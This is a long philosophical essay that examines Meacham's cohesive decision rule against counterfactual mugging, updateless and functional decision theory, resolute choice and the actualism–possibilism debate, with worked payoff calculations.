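The agent considers each set of credences, ic₁, ic₂ and so on, that she might have started with. Her current credence that she started with icᵢ is cr(icᵢ). For each set, the inner sum gives the expected utility of following the strategy, measured by her current utilities u. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighting each by cr(icᵢ).

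If she knows what her initial credences were and her values haven't changed, CoEU2 gives the same scores as CoEU. But she may have forgotten how much she originally trusted the predictor in the game with transparent boxes. Perhaps she thinks she was equally likely to have expected 99% accuracy or 50%. Taking B alone whatever she sees then scores $990,000 on the trusting credences and $500,000 on the sceptical ones, for an average of $745,000. Taking both boxes whatever she sees scores $11,000 and $501,000, for an average of $256,000. So she still has to leave the $1,000 behind. Her current evidence now affects the scores themselves, but only by changing her estimate of what she used to believe.

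The change from initial to current utilities matters more. Consider again the person who at first cares only about happiness and later only about money. CoEU ranks strategies by her initial utilities, so it requires her to go on promoting happiness after she has stopped caring about it, whereas CoEU2 has her pursue money. CoEU2 seems preferable for anyone whose values have matured since childhood. It seems worse for Ulysses if the Sirens really do change what he wants, because it would have him steer towards them, while CoEU would have him sail on as he originally wished.

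When an agent's values change, CoEU2 may therefore no longer prescribe what she would have bound herself to do, so it fits the original idea of the cohesive rule less well. The first person, for example, would have bound herself to promoting happiness before her values changed.

### A strategy for every possible agent

CoEU and CoEU2 both coordinate one person's acts at different times. Meacham suggests that one might want similar coordination between different people, and he sketches a version of the rule to provide it. A global comprehensive strategy (GCS) pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its score is

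GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) × Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ)

"Oup" stands for "objective ur-prior", the credences that anyone ought to have without any evidence. Meacham assumes here that one set of such credences is correct for everybody, so he doesn't have to choose a particular agent's priors. The agent may not be sure which set is correct, so cr(oupᵢ) is her current credence that it is oupᵢ. The utilities u are still her own. She should perform the act that the best global strategy assigns to her.

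Meacham does not apply this formula to an example, so the calculations below are not his. They use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares. Ann and Ben are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each cares only about his or her own money.

| Global strategy | Score by Ann's utilities | Score by Ben's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
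| Ann defects, Ben cooperates | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Ann cooperates, Ben defects | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Both defect | $1,000 | $1,000 |

By Ann's utilities, the best global strategy is for her to defect while Ben cooperates, and by Ben's it is the reverse. Each carries out their own part of the strategy they rank best, so both defect and get $1,000. The formula therefore does not produce cooperation between selfish agents. It requires each to defect on the supposition that the other will cooperate, even though the other is following a different global strategy.

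In some games the result is worse than a failure to cooperate. If Ann and Ben are driving towards each other, and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, the formula has both go straight. They crash, which is the outcome they both like least.

The individual rule can do better than the global one. Suppose Ann and Ben are near-perfect psychological twins. Under the evidential version of CoEU, Ann is almost certain that Ben will follow whatever strategy she follows. Cooperating then scores almost $1,000,000 and defecting scores little more than $1,000, so she cooperates. The global formula lacks this advantage because Ann can suppose that she defects while Ben cooperates, however unlikely that is.

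Meacham's formula could be repaired by adding a condition, and at least two would work. One is that Ann and Ben both value the total payout, in which case both would rank mutual cooperation first, at $2,000,000. The other is to consider only global strategies that assign the same act to people in the same position. Ann would then compare $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection.

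Even people who want the same thing can fail to coordinate under the global rule if two strategies tie. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) discusses an example from Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms, unable to communicate, each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. A global strategy on which both answer heads scores the same as one on which both answer tails, so the rule permits one player to answer heads and the other tails. In practice, most people win because a large majority choose heads.

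## Which initial beliefs the strategy is judged by

So far it has been enough to treat an agent's initial credences as whatever she believed before the story began. This leaves open how far back "initial" goes, and why beliefs she has since revised should decide what she does now. Both questions become important when she learns something that makes the best strategy look like a mistake.

### Counterfactual mugging

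Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a being named Omega, who never lies and is very good at predicting people. Omega tosses a fair coin and then approaches a woman who has never heard of the game. Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks her for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She will never meet Omega again and will get nothing in return for the $100.

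| Strategy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Score before the toss | Value once she knows it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of paying if the coin lands tails is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once she knows that it landed tails, paying only loses her $100, so EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong, points out that both would have recommended agreeing to pay if someone had asked her in advance. The evidential version of the cohesive rule requires her to pay, and with these sums it does so as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

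Nesov's figure of $4,950 depends on what it means to follow a strategy. Meacham writes of supposing that the agent will "act in accordance with" one. If the coin lands heads, Omega never asks for anything, so whatever she does accords with both the strategy of paying and the strategy of refusing. Suppose she is as likely to be someone who would pay as someone who wouldn't. Then there are four equally likely possibilities, and conditioning on her actual behaviour rules out only one of them for each strategy. The expected value is $3,300 for paying and about $3,333 for refusing, so by this rule she should refuse. We get Nesov's figure only if a strategy includes what she would do in problems that never arise.

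Paying Omega is harder to accept than leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes case. Someone who leaves the $1,000 usually goes home with a million, but the woman who pays Omega, like everyone else who pays, goes home with less than she brought. Nesov grants that giving up the money seems absurd from her present position.

### When learning makes no difference to the verdict

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to judging choices by a prior, meaning the credences an agent had before she got her evidence. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. By his prior, avocado is the better choice, but he should obviously choose hummus.

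Abram Demski, who defends this family of theories, answers in a comment that we should use the prior to rank policies, meaning functions from information to choices. Taking whichever sandwich you have found you like is a better policy than always taking avocado, even judged by the initial beliefs of someone who expects to like avocado. The objection would defeat a rule that scored single acts by initial credences, but the cohesive rule scores strategies, so it recommends hummus, as it recommended following the forecast in the umbrella example.

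Demski adds that this way of choosing amounts to updating in some problems and not in others. We can work out which. Let P(o : s) be the initial probability that the agent will observe o, supposing that she follows strategy s. Let V(o, s) be the expected utility of following s, given that she observes o. The score of the strategy is then

Score(s) = Σₒ P(o : s) × V(o, s)

where the sum runs over everything she might observe. Now assume that neither the probability of an observation nor what happens after it depends on what she would do after any other observation. If we change only what the strategy prescribes after o, the probabilities of all the other observations stay the same. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the probability of o must stay the same too. Every P(o : s) is therefore a fixed number, and the best strategy prescribes, after each observation, the act with the highest expected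 utility given that observation. Standard theory recommends the same act, provided that the agent updates by conditioning and her values don't change. (An observation with an initial probability of zero adds nothing to any score, so the cohesive rule permits anything after it.)

The assumption can fail in two ways. In the transparent boxes case, what the agent would do on seeing a full box affects how likely she is to see an empty one. In counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each have probability one half whatever she does, but what she would do on tails affects what she gets on heads.

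Even then, the two ways of evaluating her choice can agree if the effect is small. If Omega's prize were $50, paying would have an expected value of −$25 before the toss, and she should refuse on either view. The verdict also depends on which kind of supposition we use. If Omega made its prediction before the woman was born, her strategy has no causal influence on it, so she may keep her $100 under the causal version of the cohesive rule.

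### Updateless decision theory

On this point, the cohesive rule is closest to updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), before the theory had that name. Dai treats the agent as a computer program that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. The program has preferences about possible worlds, which Dai also represents as programs. For each output it could return, it works out how those worlds would run if it returned that output for that input. Then it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

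The program never lowers the probability of a world because the input seems to rule that world out. It usually doesn't need to, because a world that never gives the program this input and doesn't otherwise depend on its output adds the same amount to the value of every output. In counterfactual mugging, however, the program can't ignore the world in which the coin landed the other way, because that world contains Omega's prediction of the program's output. *Another attempt to explain UDT* makes the same point with two universes of equal weight. The agent's decision affects both, so learning which one she is in doesn't change what she should do.

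Dai also gives an example in which ordinary learning emerges from the theory. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, which someone draws one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the program outputs a probability that the ball will be red, and the more probability it gave to the colour drawn, the higher it scores. The best policy is to output the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian would get the same numbers by conditioning on the draws, but Dai's program gets them by looking for the policy with the best average score over all possible orders.

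Dai's first version chooses an output only for the input the program has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement closer to Meacham's rule. The program calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best one, and then looks up its output for the actual input. The cohesive rule works the same way, with strategies in place of mappings and decision problems in place of inputs.

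The two theories differ in what they suppose when evaluating what would happen if the agent followed a strategy. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, treats this as a separate issue from updating. Under either an evidential or a causal theory, the agent can update before ranking the options or rank them without updating. Schmied credits Meacham's paper with an early discussion of whether to update.

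### How far back is the beginning?

Nesov's calculation starts just before the toss, with an agent who knows that Omega exists and what it rewards. The woman in his story first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so her initial credences have to come from another source. Meacham suggests three possibilities.

Taken literally, her initial beliefs are the first credences she ever had. This reading at least refers to a real fact about her, but Meacham finds it arbitrary to use her first credences rather than, say, her last. Meacham's later paper on how beliefs should respond to evidence, *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, raises more problems with relying on first credences. Someone who has existed forever has none, other people's might break the laws of probability, and a robot might already have information in its memory when it is first switched on.

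Suppose the robot is switched on with the fact that Omega's coin landed tails already in its memory. Paying then has an expected value of −$100 by its first credences, so it should refuse. An otherwise identical robot that learned this fact a minute after being switched on should pay, and it is hard to believe that a minute's delay could change what the robot should do.

Meacham finds it more attractive to use the agent's ur-priors, which are the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. The two robots then get the same advice, because the result of the toss is evidence, which ur-priors exclude. But perhaps no one ever has these credences. On one account that Meacham discusses, a person's evidence includes her experiences and memories, so she always has some. On that account, what she "would have bound herself to do at the start" refers to a choice she could never have faced.

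It is also unclear what determines a particular person's ur-priors. Meacham considers counting any function as her ur-prior if conditioning it on her evidence at each time gives the credences she should have at that time. This may be enough for a theory of how beliefs should change, but the cohesive rule needs a narrower definition. If she has known all her life that the coin landed tails, a function that gives heads a probability of one half and a function that gives it one in a thousand fit her credences equally well. The expected value of paying is $4,950 under the first function and −$89.90 under the second.

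Another option is to identify her ur-priors with her evidential standards, roughly what she finds plausible apart from any evidence. Meacham considers a version of this especially promising as part of a theory of belief, if the standards must also meet certain requirements of rationality. One attraction is that it allows people's standards to change over time. For the cohesive rule this is a drawback, because an agent whose standards change may switch strategies, which a fixed starting point should prevent.

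Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third possibility, which is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Meacham compares the result to ideal observer theories, in which the right thing to do depends on how an ideally placed judge would see it. This deals with people who start life with irrational beliefs. But if the agent's "situation" includes information she was born with, the ideal subject will have that information too, and the problem of the two robots returns. If it doesn't, the ideal subject seems to be just someone with the correct ur-priors. Meacham also mentions using the ideal subject's utilities, but the rule might then require the agent to pursue things she has never wanted.

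### One correct starting point or many

Objective Bayesians think everyone should have the same ur-priors, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ from person to person. In standard theory, two people's ur-priors can stop mattering once the two share enough evidence, but under the cohesive rule they can matter indefinitely.

Suppose, for instance, that Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias in front of two people. One person's ur-priors give heads a probability of one half, and the other's give it one in a thousand. Both see the coin land tails, and Omega asks each of them for $100. They are equally certain of the result, have the same evidence and face the same options. Yet the first should pay and the second should refuse, and on the subjective view neither has made a mistake.

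An objective Bayesian can say that at least one of them has the wrong ur-priors. If they know that the coin is fair, the right answer seems clear, because credences should match known chances, but other cases are less clear. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega and nothing to people who would pay. Let p be the initial probability of meeting No-mega, and assume that otherwise the agent meets Omega. Paying Omega then scores $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing scores $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%. When Omega turns up, the agent knows that she hasn't met No-mega, but the rule still ranks strategies by the initial probabilities. She therefore needs the correct value of p in the absence of any evidence, and a guess isn't enough if the theory is to determine what she ought to do.

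A comment on Schmied's essay proposes a less remote starting point: any time before the agent learned that she would face the problem. The woman could then keep everything she knows about coins and about how often strangers are reliable predictors. This is much closer to how people think about such cases. But the starting point would vary from problem to problem, so no single set of credences could be used to rank her strategies for all of them.

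### Acting on what one believes now

Meacham's reply to people who think an agent should do what is reasonable by her current credences depends on what "reasonable" means. The reply works against that form of the complaint, but the complaint can be made without the word. The woman knows that the coin landed tails, and in every possibility she still takes seriously, refusing leaves her $100 richer than paying. Someone can find this decisive without any view about how to weigh uncertain outcomes, so the complaint now assumes much less than standard theory does. To reject it, a defender of the rule has to say that money the woman would have received in a situation she knows isn't actual can give her a reason to pay. That may be true, but it needs an argument.

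Meacham argues that the rule gives intuitively correct advice, but his cases support the use of initial credences less than one might expect. Satan's Apple doesn't favour initial credences over current ones, because Eve learns nothing relevant between offers, and a rule that ranked whole strategies by her current credences would also let her stop. Initial and current credences do lead to different advice in the transparent boxes case, but Meacham himself lists the cohesive verdict there among the rule's counterintuitive consequences. The remaining case is the walker between Damascus and Aleppo, whose credences change with every step, and it works only with involuntary steps. Counterfactual mugging seems to count against the rule. Meacham has shown that the complaint doesn't refute his theory, but he has given little reason to judge strategies by initial credences.

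A symmetrical version of the mugging may provide a better one. Omega now asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays out $10,000 if it predicts that the woman would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. She gains $9,900 for certain if she would pay on both results, and nothing if she would refuse on both. Neither side of the coin is unlucky, so refusing is harder to defend. However, an evidential agent who updates may also pay, because her paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. The case is therefore mainly an argument against people who see no connection between the two choices.

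### Caring about oneself in particular

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Dai suggests that some people's values may give them reason to resist updateless advice. The comment concerns MacAskill's Bomb case, in which updateless theories can tell someone to choose a painful death. In updateless decision theory, a utility function assigns a value to each complete history of the world, and that value can't depend on which person in the history the agent is. But people plausibly do care which person they are, and want things to go well for themselves in particular, as the person who is here now, not just for anyone who fits their description. Dai calls such values indexical, after words like "I" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when.

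The same point arises in counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by running a conscious simulation of the woman. If the coin lands heads, the simulation hears that it landed tails, decides whether to pay, and then ends. If the coin lands tails, the real woman hears the same thing. When she hears Omega's request, she can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real woman, so she gives each a probability of one half. If she cares about the real woman's money in either case, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, even by her current credences. If she cares only about what happens to herself from now on, paying is worth −$50, because she gains nothing if she is the simulation and loses $100 if she is the real woman.

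Another commenter objects that even a person with indexical values would have bound herself in advance to the choice that updateless theory recommends, so her reluctance now only shows that she failed to make a useful commitment. Dai agrees that she would have wanted to bind herself, but points out that she can answer that she didn't, and that acting otherwise is rational given what she now cares about. Dai doesn't know how to reply to her without showing that her values are somehow wrong.

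One could instead keep the updateless rule and change the utilities, so that they count only people who find themselves in her present position. Meacham's second formula, CoEU2, allows this because it uses the agent's current utilities. In Nesov's original story, if the woman now cares only about the person whom Omega has asked for money, what happens on heads makes no difference to her, and by the formula she should refuse. Dai replies that she would then be selfish in a new and perhaps alien way, and might reasonably want to think for a long time before adopting such values. Dai sees no similar difficulty for an AI, since there seems to be no reason to build one with indexical values.

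## Plans actually made and plans one would have made

Someone who pays Omega after the coin has landed tails acts against what her present reasons seem to favour. Several older theories also allow this, but most require that she has already made a plan, given an assurance or acquired a disposition. The cohesive rule requires only that she would have bound herself to act this way.

The difference shows up when an agent meets a problem she never foresaw. Greene quotes an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He tells her that he predicted her answer on Friday, and that he put $1,000,000 in her account if he expected her to refuse. His predictions are usually right. She has never heard of him or his offers.

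According to the evidential version of the cohesive rule, she should refuse. Its strategies cover even problems she has never thought about, so she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier plan. Meacham stresses that the rule is no more demanding than standard theory in this respect.

The causal version also gives an answer in principle, but it may be hard to find. Greene points out that the woman's ur-priors leave open whether she is living before or after Friday's prediction. A strategy of refusing can cause the deposit only if she is living before the prediction. With a nearly perfect predictor, refusing scores higher if the initial probability that she is living before the prediction is above about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that anyone could specify such a probability for an agent with no evidence.

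### Resolutions and plans

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser works out which plan has the highest expected utility and resolves to follow it. She later acts on that resolution, even if another act then looks better. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor that the chooser drops when she recognises the best plan. Her later choice depends on how the options compared when she made the resolution.

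If the woman had heard about the psychologist on Thursday, she could have resolved to refuse, and on Monday she would have refused. But she had no warning and made no resolution, so McClennen's theory, like CDT, has her take the $1,000.

McClennen's justification for keeping a resolution also requires more than the cohesive rule does. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. The defence is that coordinating her choices over time saves resources she values at both times. It is hard to see how an agent who knows that the coin landed tails could give this defence for paying Omega.

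Michael Bratman's theory starts from the fact that people rely on plans to manage complicated projects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, Bratman thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that a planner should also consider how she will see matters once the plan is complete. Someone who wants to save for retirement may prefer, every payday, to spend the money on a small treat. She should keep saving because she would come to regret a long series of exceptions.

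A plan can also settle a choice that the agent's values leave open. In John Broome's example, Abraham must either sacrifice his son or disobey God. Suppose the values involved are too different to weigh against each other, so neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Abraham can reasonably set out for the mountain and just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, and he would have done better to stay at home. He would have avoided this if he had made a plan and kept to it. The cohesive rule gives less protection, because it lets an agent switch between strategies that tie, as the walker between Damascus and Aleppo could.

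Bratman's theory doesn't help the woman on Monday, because she has no plan to keep. Even for agents who have plans, Bratman favours only a limited form of "two-tier consequentialism", which judges acts by general habits or rules and judges the habits or rules by their consequences. He limits it to prevent "rule-worship", or following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. He attributes an unrestricted form to McClennen, and conjectures that this form may be more suitable for designing artificial planners with limited resources.

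### Gauthier's dispositions and assurances

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier called a disposition rational if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. On his view, an act that expresses a rational disposition is also rational. This theory can apply to problems the agent never foresaw, because a disposition can be general. But Greene notes that it leaves open when to assess the disposition. Before Friday, the woman would do best with a disposition to refuse the psychologist's money, and after Friday with a disposition to accept it.

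Derek Parfit objected that a useful disposition can lead to a terrible act. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to enslave the other, who can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

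Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, assesses ways of deliberating instead. He counts a way of deliberating as rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, given both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. Suppose two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. One farmer's crops ripen first, and she is about to retire to Florida, so she will gain nothing by returning her neighbour's help once she has received it. If she considers only the future consequences of each act, she can't sincerely assure her neighbour that she will help him, and he leaves her to harvest alone. If she deliberates in a way that takes her assurances seriously, she gets his help and is better off even after returning it.

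Gauthier draws the same lesson from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A donor who is very good at judging intentions will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and by eight o'clock drinking it can't affect whether you have the money. Kavka therefore thought that drinking it would be irrational.

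Gauthier disagrees. He argues that if nothing else would convince the donor, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. Deciding to drink gets you the same million without the miserable night. An opponent can accept that it is rational to decide to drink but deny that it is rational to drink. Gauthier replies that being rational would then keep you from achieving your own aims.

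The cohesive rule's verdict depends on how we describe the puzzle. If your intention reflects the strategy you follow, the best strategy is to drink. If forming the intention is a separate act, the best strategy may be to form it and then not drink. Gauthier accepts that a person could do both, but denies that anyone could choose them together as a single course of action.

Gauthier also holds that a person should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. In one of his examples, the farmer gets 8 units of benefit if she returns her neighbour's help and is lucky (probability 0.8), and nothing if she returns it and is unlucky. If they both harvest alone, she gets 5. An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to her, so it seems worth giving. But if she is unlucky, keeping it leaves her with nothing, and she would have had 5 without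 it, so by Gauthier's condition she should break it. Her neighbour can foresee this. He gets 10 if she returns his help, nothing if she doesn't and 9 if he works alone. Helping her is therefore worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, and he declines.

Gauthier previously held that the farmer should keep her word as long as her original calculation was sound. He gave this up because keeping her word would mean disregarding her later discovery that the commitment had turned out badly. The cohesive rule is close to the view he gave up, except that the agent need not have made any commitment. If her neighbour can tell which strategy she follows, then under the evidential version she should return his help even when she is unlucky.

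A general policy can justify some actions that Gauthier's condition rules out. Someone with a policy of keeping risky assurances may lose by keeping one of them but still be better off than if she had never adopted the policy. The same reasoning can justify carrying out some failed threats, but not an "apocalyptic" threat, because she would lose more if it failed than the whole policy could gain her.

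On Monday, the woman has made no commitment that bears on the psychologist's offer. Under Gauthier's later theory, she may therefore take the $1,000, unless she already has a policy broad enough to cover the offer.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's original disposition-based theory. Fisher assesses dispositions at a "critical point", which must come early enough for them to influence the prediction. By a disposition he means a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, so the woman can have one without ever having thought about psychologists and bank accounts. With the critical point before Friday, on his theory she should refuse the money. Of the four alternatives to the cohesive rule, Fisher's deals with unforeseen problems most clearly.

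### Whether an imagined plan has the same authority

Philosophers disagree about how much authority even a real plan has. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* defines resoluteness as willingness to stick to a plan even if one believes it conflicts with one's current preferences. Andreou argues that some benefits of cooperation and self-control are available only to people who can commit themselves to an option they will not prefer. This is a reply to the worry that commitment can seem redundant if one prefers the option anyway and irrational if one doesn't. If rational people can be resolute, paying to remove one's own options may be needlessly roundabout.

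Andreou also questions the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating, which Gauthier's argument relies on. Either can be judged as a whole or as it unfolds through time. Andreou suggests that if we judge both in the same way, our judgments about which alternative is best won't conflict.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think that plans matter less than this literature assumes. Someone taking a break from writing a memo can always surf the web for one more second and still meet the deadline, but she can't do so indefinitely. She has to stop in time, but not at a moment she planned in advance. In more recent work, Bratman also moves away from the idea that rational people act against their current preferences, and suggests that they may instead be under rational pressure to change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that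 a person should resist repeated small temptations when giving in to all of them would be disastrous, but there is no such agreement about drinking the toxin.

Even if resoluteness is rational, the usual reasons for it don't clearly extend to plans that nobody made. Keeping a real plan can spare the agent from deliberating again, and being someone who keeps her word can win her a neighbour's help. The woman on Monday hasn't deliberated or given her word to anyone. A defender of the cohesive rule can still argue that people who would refuse the psychologist's money tend to be richer, but this argument appeals to results rather than to the authority of plans.

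### The alcoholic who should go to the bar

The cohesive rule does not require willpower because it evaluates each strategy on the supposition that the agent follows it. This causes trouble when the agent expects not to follow a strategy, as Meacham's alcoholic does. Suppose that staying at home has a utility of 0, going to the bar without drinking 2, and going to the bar and drinking −10, and that she is 90% confident she would drink if she went.

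| Option | Standard theory | Cohesive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the bar | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.8 | 2, for the strategy "go and do not drink" |

Under standard theory, her later drinking is something to predict, and she should stay at home. The cohesive rule requires her to go to the bar. If she then drinks, she breaks the rule, although she followed it by going. Meacham admits that this is one of the rule's counterintuitive consequences.

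The example also complicates the claim that the rule needs no willpower. The rule applies even to people without willpower, but the first half of its advice may be good only for those who have it. If the alcoholic could bind herself not to drink, she could safely go to the bar. Since she can't, she faces a different problem, which is the point Meacham makes against the Binding Principle. It seems fair to ask why she should be guided by what she would do if she could bind herself, when she can't.

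### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers disagree about cases with the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) takes a standard example from Holly Smith, in which a student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper. If she agrees and writes them, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. She is able to write them, but if she agrees, she won't.

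Possibilists say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say that she should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. The cohesive rule resembles possibilism about what is good for the agent, while standard theory resembles actualism but uses probabilities in place of known facts about what she would do.

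One argument for possibilism is that people shouldn't escape their obligations through their own willingness to do wrong. Procrastinate can keep her promises, so the fact that she would let the student down seems too easy an excuse for not agreeing. Simple versions of actualism also produce obligations that nobody could fulfil together. Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining is better than agreeing, but she also ought to agree and write the comments, because that is better than declining.

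The main argument against possibilism is that following part of its advice can lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to agree even if the student would commit suicide after getting no job. They reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree, and may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the comments. A defender of the cohesive rule could similarly say that the alcoholic ought to go and stay sober, but that if she is going to drink, she ought to stay at home. This is sensible advice, but the cohesive rule only tells her to go, so the defender would have to add the conditional part.

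Actualists also point out that a friend who knew Procrastinate well would advise her to decline. Possibilists answer that the best advice isn't always true. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and lives depend on the child turning right, you should say "turn left". This reply is less convincing for the alcoholic, who is deciding for herself and can't easily follow advice she believes is false.

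Christopher Woodard argues that actualism is more plausible when only the agent's own interests are at stake. A nervous flyer who would never board the plane seems to have good reason not to buy the ticket, even though she could board. Michael Zimmerman replies that moral and prudential cases both turn on what the agent can control, and that the flyer can control whether she boards. Intuitions about prudential cases are mixed. If Woodard is right, that is a problem for the cohesive rule, because it is a theory of prudential cases.

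Some positions fall in between. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, describe a course of action as "securable" if the agent can now form an intention that would lead her to carry it out. Under securitism, only securable courses of action count as options. Under a cohesive rule with this restriction, the alcoholic would stay at home if nothing she could now intend would stop her from drinking at the bar. But the restricted rule would also help Eve less. If she would accept every later piece of Satan's apple whatever she now intended, no strategy of stopping would be securable for her. She would lose the Garden whether or not she took the first piece, so she should take it under the restricted rule, as under standard theory.

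## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's decision procedure

The cohesive rule has an agent suppose that she follows a certain strategy, whereas functional decision theory (FDT) has her suppose that a mathematical function has a certain output. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her brain computes this function when she decides. A copy of her would compute it too, and a good predictor may use an accurate model of it. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome if everything that computes the function or accurately models it gave that output.

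In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) put the idea in a slogan: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A revised version, by Levinstein and Soares, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

### Subjunctive dependence

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 if someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display can infer what the other shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems "subjunctively depends" on the function they both compute. If one calculator sometimes makes mistakes, the connection is weaker but still there.

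They distinguish subjunctive dependence from mere correlation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. They also count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, someone who writes down whatever the Paris calculator shows would have written a different number if it had shown a different number.

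The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the difference this makes. An agent and her psychological twin, who know that they reason in the same way, face the same choice and payoffs as Ann and Ben did. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect.

Under CDT, the agent holds her twin's choice fixed. Defecting then earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons likewise, and they get $1,000 each. Under EDT, she cooperates because her cooperating would be good evidence that her twin cooperates. Under FDT, she also cooperates, but because she and her twin compute the same function. She therefore considers only two possibilities. Either it returns "cooperate" and she gets $1,000,000, or it returns "defect" and she gets $1,000.

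### The formulas for CDT and FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules like this:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. E stands for expected value, and "argmax" gives the act a with the highest expected value. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

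In the CDT formula, the agent sets the variable Act, which represents what her body does, and the arrows in G represent causes. In the FDT formula, she sets a variable that represents the output of her decision function, and G includes logical dependencies as well as causal ones. (The formula mentions FDT on both sides, but this is harmless. An agent can have a variable for the result of a calculation before she knows the result.)

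In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is downstream of the function's output, because the predictor modelled the function. It isn't downstream of Act, so setting Act leaves the probability of a full box unchanged. The probability that box B is full is 0.99 if the agent sets the output to one-boxing and 0.01 if she sets it to two-boxing. The expected payoffs are therefore the same as under EDT, although she neither conditions on her act nor thinks that her choice sends a signal into the past.

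Both formulas take the graph as given. For causal graphs, Pearl has worked out how to learn the arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### How observations enter the formula

CDT's formula contains the condition Obs = x, so the agent discards every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen. FDT's formula has no such condition, and x appears only in the name of the variable she sets. Her observation therefore determines which variable she sets but doesn't change her probabilities.

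Suppose the agent sees that both transparent boxes are full. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, the prediction concerns only what she would do on seeing both full. Her graph has one variable for her output on seeing B full and another for her output on seeing it empty, and she sets the first. Let q be her probability that she would take both boxes if B were empty.

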